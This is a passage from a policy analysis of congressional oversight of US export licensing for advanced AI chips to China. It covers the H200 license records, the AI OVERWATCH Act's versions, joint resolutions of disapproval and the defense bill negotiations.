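Oversight combines three powers that do not always go together: knowing about a sale, stopping it or attaching conditions, and holding whoever approved it to account. In early 2026 BIS knew who wanted H200s and could have refused any buyer. Congress could ask to see the applications but had no quick way to stop a license, and the public did not see the records until November.

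### How the options differ

Removing the controls would end license applications and leave only the ordinary customs filings that exporters submit when goods leave the United States. These list the buyer and the type and value of the goods, but not the buyer's planned use. They would also miss most of the trade, because without the January rule's testing requirement, H200s would go straight from Taiwan to China. Officials would have to piece the trade together from company accounts, which do not name most buyers, and from foreign customs statistics.

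If controls were removed and BIS later learned of shipments it objected to, it could reimpose restrictions, just as it restricted the H20 in April 2025. But it could stop only later shipments, because those it had learned about would already have arrived. No official would be accountable for a particular sale, because none would have approved it. Congress could blame only the administration that ended the controls.

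Under a presumption of approval, exporters would still file applications, so the government would keep most of its knowledge of proposed sales. Its power to stop a sale would be weaker, because an official who objects would have only days to win the argument. It would also be harder to establish who is responsible for an approval. When an official approves 75,000 chips for a ride-hailing company after case-by-case review, Congress can ask why the official made that decision. With a presumption of approval, the official could answer that nobody showed a reason to refuse. BIS could reduce this problem by recording in each file which departments objected and how the dispute ended.

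Stronger enforcement helps the government learn what happens to chips after a sale, which license files don't show, but it gives nobody a say over approvals. BIS could have had every inspector in its 2027 budget request in place last spring and still licensed 150,000 chips to Tencent. Outsiders also struggle to judge enforcement decisions because investigators have good reasons to keep their work secret. A long silence about a company like Megaspeed may mean that agents are building a case or that somebody has told them to leave the company alone.

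| Option | Knowing about a sale | Stopping or conditioning it | Holding someone to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the controls | From accounts and customs data, after delivery | Only by restoring the controls | For the policy, but not for any one sale |
| Presumption of approval | From an application, before delivery | Possible, but objectors have to make the case | Possible, though officials can point to the default |
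| Stronger enforcement | From checks, after delivery | By seizing chips or listing buyers, but not by refusing licenses | Difficult while investigations are secret |

### Who may see the license files

ECRA requires BIS to keep license applications and decisions from the public unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. Companies have a fair claim to this protection because competitors could learn from an application who is buying, how much and when.

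Congress has more access. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) quotes a clause that requires BIS to provide "any information obtained at any time" under the export rules if the chair or ranking minority member of a responsible committee asks for it. The ranking minority member is the committee's senior member from the party that does not control the chamber. This right is unusually strong because minority members can usually request documents but not insist on them.

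Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrats on the two main committees, used their statutory right to licensing information on December 22, 2025, two weeks after President Trump announced the H200 sales. They asked to receive the records behind the decision by January 12 and to be briefed before BIS approved any license. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, 2025) describes the right as covering applications, approvals, conditions and the evidence behind a decision. In July 2026 Warren used the right again to ask about a gap in the due diligence rule for chip manufacturers. That rule had relied on a worldwide license requirement that BIS stopped enforcing when it abandoned the Diffusion Rule.

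Under ECRA, congressional committees have a right to request only the information that BIS collects under the export rules. That probably excludes a president's instructions or a call from a company's lawyer. ECRA sets no deadline for an answer and no penalty for ignoring a request. If a committee gets nothing, it has to issue a subpoena, which normally requires the majority's support, or try to cut the agency's budget.

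ECRA also bars a congressional committee from disclosing confidential files unless the full committee decides that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the H200 records on November 19, 2026, it said in a press release that its chair, Brian Mast, had exercised his authorities under the act. The release did not mention a vote, so it is unclear whether the full committee made that decision.

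Publication of the records gave outsiders their first chance to check the administration's account of the sales. But the records stopped at May 11, more than six months before publication, so they left out later approvals such as the one for a unit of ZTE. BIS had issued the licenses long before anyone outside the government could object to a particular buyer.

### The annual report to Congress

Congress tried to get some of this information automatically. Public Law 119-34, which Trump signed on August 19, 2025, requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress every year on applications to export to certain companies in D:5 countries, including China. For each application, the report must give the applicant, product, end user, estimated value, decision and results of any end-use checks. The public gets only overall statistics.

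The first report was due within a year of the signing. There appears to be no public confirmation that BIS delivered it. Most of the contents are confidential, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if it had not.

Even a report delivered on time would probably omit most of the H200 approvals. The law covers companies on the Entity List or on BIS's Military End-User List, which names foreign companies that BIS associates with armed forces. The Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies does not count. Tencent and ByteDance, the two largest approved buyers, do not appear to be on either BIS list, so the report could leave out the roughly 300,000 chips that BIS approved for them. Congress could fix this by extending the report to every license for an advanced AI chip.

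### The AI OVERWATCH Act, from review to ban

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Mast introduced on December 18, 2025, would make BIS send Congress the files before a sale instead of waiting for a request. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), required BIS to send two committees a copy of each application at least 30 days before approving a sale to China or another country of concern. It let Congress block the sale by passing a joint resolution and set up a fast track for the vote. It did not permanently ban any chip.

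The House Foreign Affairs Committee added a ban when it approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026. BIS would have to refuse every application to sell a "restricted" chip to a country of concern, while H200-class chips would go through the 30-day review. Later versions set the threshold for restricted chips at a TPP of 21,000, the same figure BIS uses for lenient review, so the ban would cover the Blackwell B200.

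Despite the lopsided vote, Republicans and Democrats disagreed about the H200, which Trump had decided to sell to China. Meeks said he wished the bill had banned H200 sales outright. Voting along party lines, the committee rejected an amendment from Democrat Gabe Amo stating that selling H200s to China endangers national security, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The parties did agree about Blackwells, which Trump had already said China should not have.

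A bipartisan group of senators proposed the SAFE CHIPS Act on December 4, 2025, four days before Trump's H200 announcement. The bill would have required BIS, for 30 months, to refuse licenses for any chip better than those China could already buy, which would have ruled out the H200. The Lobby News' *S. 3374* (2025) shows that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee the day it was proposed. Congress has since focused on the AI OVERWATCH Act.

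Jim Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version on April 30 with two more senators from each party. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) has the same ban and 30-day wait but leaves out the joint resolution, so Congress would see each H200 sale a month in advance but have no special procedure for stopping it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast offered for the House defense bill in June, keeps the resolution but drops the original fast track. To protect confidential information, a resolution could mention only the type and number of chips and who would receive them.

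| Version | Ban on Blackwell-class chips | Congress's power over H200-class sales |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | None | 30-day review and a fast-track vote to block |
| House committee, January 2026 | Yes, with no end date | 30-day review and a vote to block |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Yes, with no end date | 30-day review, but no special vote |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Yes, with no end date | 30-day review and a vote to block, but no fast track |
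| Senate defense bill, July 2026 | 18 months | Commerce must certify facts to Congress before approval |
| Defense bill compromise, December 2026 | At least 18 months, or permanent, depending on the report | Text not yet public |

Several versions would also cancel existing licenses for covered chips. That would end the approvals BIS granted this year and would probably stop Nvidia from handing over any H200s it still owns in Hong Kong. BIS would then have to refuse new applications until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, so the administration would partly control how long the freeze lasted.

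The bills cover more chips than the current thresholds do, including data-center chips with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, such as the H20. They exclude chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, so Congress might not be told about the 3 million RTX Pro cards that Chinese companies have reportedly ordered. Sales to the Gulf would not be reviewed either, because the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are not countries of concern under the bills. Meeks and Warren complained in December 2025 that BIS had just approved about $1 billion of chips for those two countries.

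### What BIS would have to certify

The certifications could stop more sales than a vote in Congress. Under the April and June texts, BIS would have to certify that the government has no information indicating that the buyer supports, even indirectly, China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities. BIS probably could not honestly certify this for Tencent while the Pentagon lists it as having military ties.

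BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not harm the US advantage over China in total installed computing power. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every sale, since each chip that reaches China slightly reduces the US lead. But an official who wanted to approve sales could argue that one order makes no noticeable difference. The Diffusion Rule's country caps addressed this weakness.

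Congress would know who was responsible for each certification, but it would have to judge for itself whether the certification was honest, because ECRA shields BIS's decisions from most court review. The bills help by requiring BIS to give Congress the analysis behind each certification, along with any dissenting assessment from the director of national intelligence.

The version in the Senate defense bill seems to require less. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), Commerce would certify that a sale does not reduce US supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on users and uses, or help unauthorized parties get remote access. Most of this resembles what exporters already promise under the January rule, and the main change is that an official would have to certify it.

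### How a joint resolution works

A joint resolution of disapproval works like an ordinary bill. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

Congress once had a stronger power to block arms sales. Under the 1976 arms export law, the two chambers could block a sale without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down that kind of veto in 1983, and in 1986 Congress switched to joint resolutions for arms sales. FDD Action (2026), which supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, says the bill would apply the process that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The notice period dates from then, but the House bill's blocking power is the weaker 1986 version.

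Suppose BIS tells Congress on March 1 that it plans to license 75,000 H200s. It could issue the license on March 31 unless a resolution blocking it had become law by then. The president can hold a resolution for ten days, not counting Sundays, before vetoing it, and both chambers would then have to vote again to override him. Congress would have to pass the resolution by about March 17 to be sure of time for an override. It could still pass a law canceling the license later, but some of the chips might already have been exported.

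The fast track in Mast's original bill would have made this schedule possible in the Senate. The arms sales procedure there lets supporters force a vote if a committee doesn't act on a resolution, and it limits debate so that opponents cannot filibuster. In the House, the resolution would have had priority only after a committee approved it, so a chair who opposed it could still have blocked it. Without a fast track, supporters would need floor time from party leaders in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

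A veto makes success much less likely. In the Congress that begins in January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even a united Democratic Party would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to vote against their own president over one shipment. Many Republicans dislike these sales, but voting to override would be harder for them than supporting a general rule in committee.

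Lawmakers have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval against arms sales, and none has blocked a sale, according to Khawam. The count leaves out sales that presidents changed to avoid defeat. In 1986, for example, President Reagan dropped Stinger missiles from a package for Saudi Arabia. He then vetoed a resolution against the rest of the package, and the Senate still came within one vote of overriding him.

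Khawam argues that the real power over arms sales lies in an informal step before the official notice. The State Department usually tells the committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days ahead, and a chair or ranking member can ask it to wait. The department generally agrees, because both sides prefer to settle disputes quietly. But these holds have no legal force, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel.

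The AI OVERWATCH Act does not create an informal step, and Khawam doubts that one will develop under an administration that opposes the bill's purpose. A compulsory notice would still be useful. The committees would have seen Maginfra and New Matrix, the suspected smuggling fronts in Nvidia's applications, at least a month before BIS could approve any sale through them, and could have sent staff to check their offices, which were empty.

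### The defense bill

Attaching the ban to the annual defense bill largely avoids the veto problem. To stop it, Trump would have to veto the whole bill, including a pay raise for the armed forces. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him. He could veto a resolution against a single chip sale without blocking anything else.

The House passed its version of the defense policy bill 219 to 206 on July 22, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That version had no comparable chip provisions, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Senators put the AI OVERWATCH Act into a large package of amendments to their own version, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. But the Senate failed to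 open debate on the bill in July, when Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the cost. Negotiators from the two chambers are now settling the final text.

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including all three measures in the bill on December 3, shortly before Jensen Huang testified to the committee. Eastland reports that this was the last approval the measures needed for inclusion, that they had changed little, and that negotiators could release the full bill within days. The negotiators had not released it by December 5. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and the White House usually lobbies for changes at this stage. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, supporters will have to start again.

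Reports differ on how long the ban on Blackwell-class chips would last. Lau and colleagues wrote on December 1 that the updated act would ban sales permanently and also ban remote access to the chips. After Scott's approval, Eastland reported that the ban would last at least 18 months. Eastland's account is newer, so it is more likely to match the final text, but both could be correct if the ban is permanent and its thresholds are fixed for 18 months. Similarly, the committee's ban in January had no end date, but BIS could change the thresholds after two years, which explains why Meeks said it would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years.

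The bill could also impose a ban that expires. Banks's office said in July that the bill would extend Trump's existing policy "for 18 months", and *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by Banks's office, said senators had shortened the ban from two years. If an 18-month ban took effect this December, it would end in June 2028, while Trump was still in office, and BIS could then approve Blackwell sales unless Congress acted again. If the end of the 18 months only allowed BIS to change the thresholds, the ban would continue until BIS changed them. Under the earlier texts, changing them would require a majority vote of the reviewing departments, a finding that the change would not harm national security, and consultation with Congress.

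What happens to the joint resolution matters as much for H200 sales. If negotiators followed the Senate's approach, Congress would learn more about each sale but would still need to pass an ordinary law to stop one.

### Delay and politics

Darrell Issa, a California Republican who voted present in committee, told colleagues that "Congress is not a good regulator". He worried that a review at the end of the licensing process would hold up production. Licensing at BIS took an average of 62 days in 2025, so a 30-day review would bring the total to about 92. For applications sent to Congress between July 10 and September 7, the review would take 60 days, bringing the total to about 122.

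The review covers only advanced chips for China and a few other adversaries, so the extra month or two would not burden routine exports to allies. It also matters little compared with Nvidia's lead times and Beijing's own delays. Issa suggested moving the review to the start of the process, so that Congress and the agencies could work at the same time. This would save most of the extra month, but lawmakers would have to judge a sale before they knew its conditions or whether the Defense Department objected. A short second notice when BIS reached its decision would solve most of that problem.

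The worry about politics is harder to answer. Members of Congress might oppose a buyer because it was in the news, or support one because a supplier had a factory in their state. They are also open to lobbying. In the days before the January vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill, two of them with the same typo. Khawam reports that several had ties to a public relations firm known for undisclosed political campaigns. Nobody has established who paid for the posts, if anyone did, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. But Nvidia had openly and successfully lobbied to defeat the GAIN AI Act the year before.

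Company influence is therefore a good reason to prefer Congress to the Commerce Department only if the process in Congress is easier to see. It usually is, because members vote in public and lobbyists have to register. By contrast, Nvidia's general counsel collected Chinese buyers' edits to the Commerce Department's proposed license conditions, and outsiders learned of it only because a congressional committee questioned him.

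### Chips in talks with China

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who favors selling chips, objected that the bill would limit the president's room to bargain, and endorsed a post saying that it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". Chip controls have been useful in negotiations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of the H20 in July 2025 to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. The administration later shelved its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies when Beijing threatened to retaliate.

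Critics see the same events as the main reason for Congress to step in. Khawam notes that the United States had long refused to negotiate over national security controls, even when China pressed hard for better chips under President Biden. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesman replied that the Biden administration had let critical technologies flow overseas and that Trump ran the strictest export controls in modern history, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The Biden administration allowed some Nvidia chips into China, but it did not take a share of the revenue or offer licenses in return for magnets.

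Trading licenses for other benefits is not always wrong. The armed forces need rare-earth magnets too, and a president may reasonably decide to allow some H20 sales in exchange for them. But these trades weaken the review of individual buyers. If the president has promised Beijing approvals, or the Treasury expects a quarter of the revenue from each sale, an official who finds a problem with one buyer has a strong reason to keep quiet. Congress could reduce this problem without banning such trades by requiring a notice period, which would make the administration explain the security risk of each sale while it could still reverse its decision.

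A legal limit can also help a negotiator. If Congress has banned Blackwell sales, Beijing cannot expect the president to offer them, and it has less reason to hold back concessions in the hope that he will. Trump already opposes such sales, so the ban would take away little of his bargaining room unless he changed his mind, which is the possibility the bill's supporters want to guard against.

Sacks also endorsed the claim that the bill was an assault on presidential authority. As a legal objection, this is weak, because the president's power over exports comes mostly from Congress, which has taken back such decisions before. In the defense bill for fiscal 1999, Congress moved commercial satellites to the stricter arms export rules because it feared that China was learning too much from launching them.

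The satellite case is also the best argument against a permanent ban. American satellite makers complained for years that the stricter rules were driving customers to European rivals, but Congress did not let the president relax them until the defense bill for fiscal 2013. Khawam would prefer to let Congress review every chip sale, including sales of Blackwells, because a review can adapt as technology and politics change. But without a ban, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution to block a sale, and a joint resolution has never stopped an arms sale. A ban that expires after a few years unless Congress renews it would be a reasonable compromise, provided that it did not expire while the administration it was meant to restrain was still in office.

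### Inquiries into the Commerce Department

Congress can also investigate decisions after the fact, and is about to do much more of this. House Democrats have begun examining whether Nvidia holdings linked to Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, according to Lau and colleagues. Schumer has promised inquiries into both the administration and Nvidia's leadership. Five senior Democratic senators want to know why Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. After Huang testified, Warren said his conduct showed "why he cannot be trusted" to operate without regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

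The Democrats will control both chambers from January, so they will be able to subpoena the emails, meeting notes and testimony that the right to see license files under ECRA probably does not cover. Investigators could find out how BIS got from 3.4 million requested chips to 879,868, whether it adopted the Chinese buyers' edits, and who decided to hand the Megaspeed case to the Justice Department. The administration could claim executive privilege over advice to the president, and the court fight could last for much of Trump's remaining two years in office.
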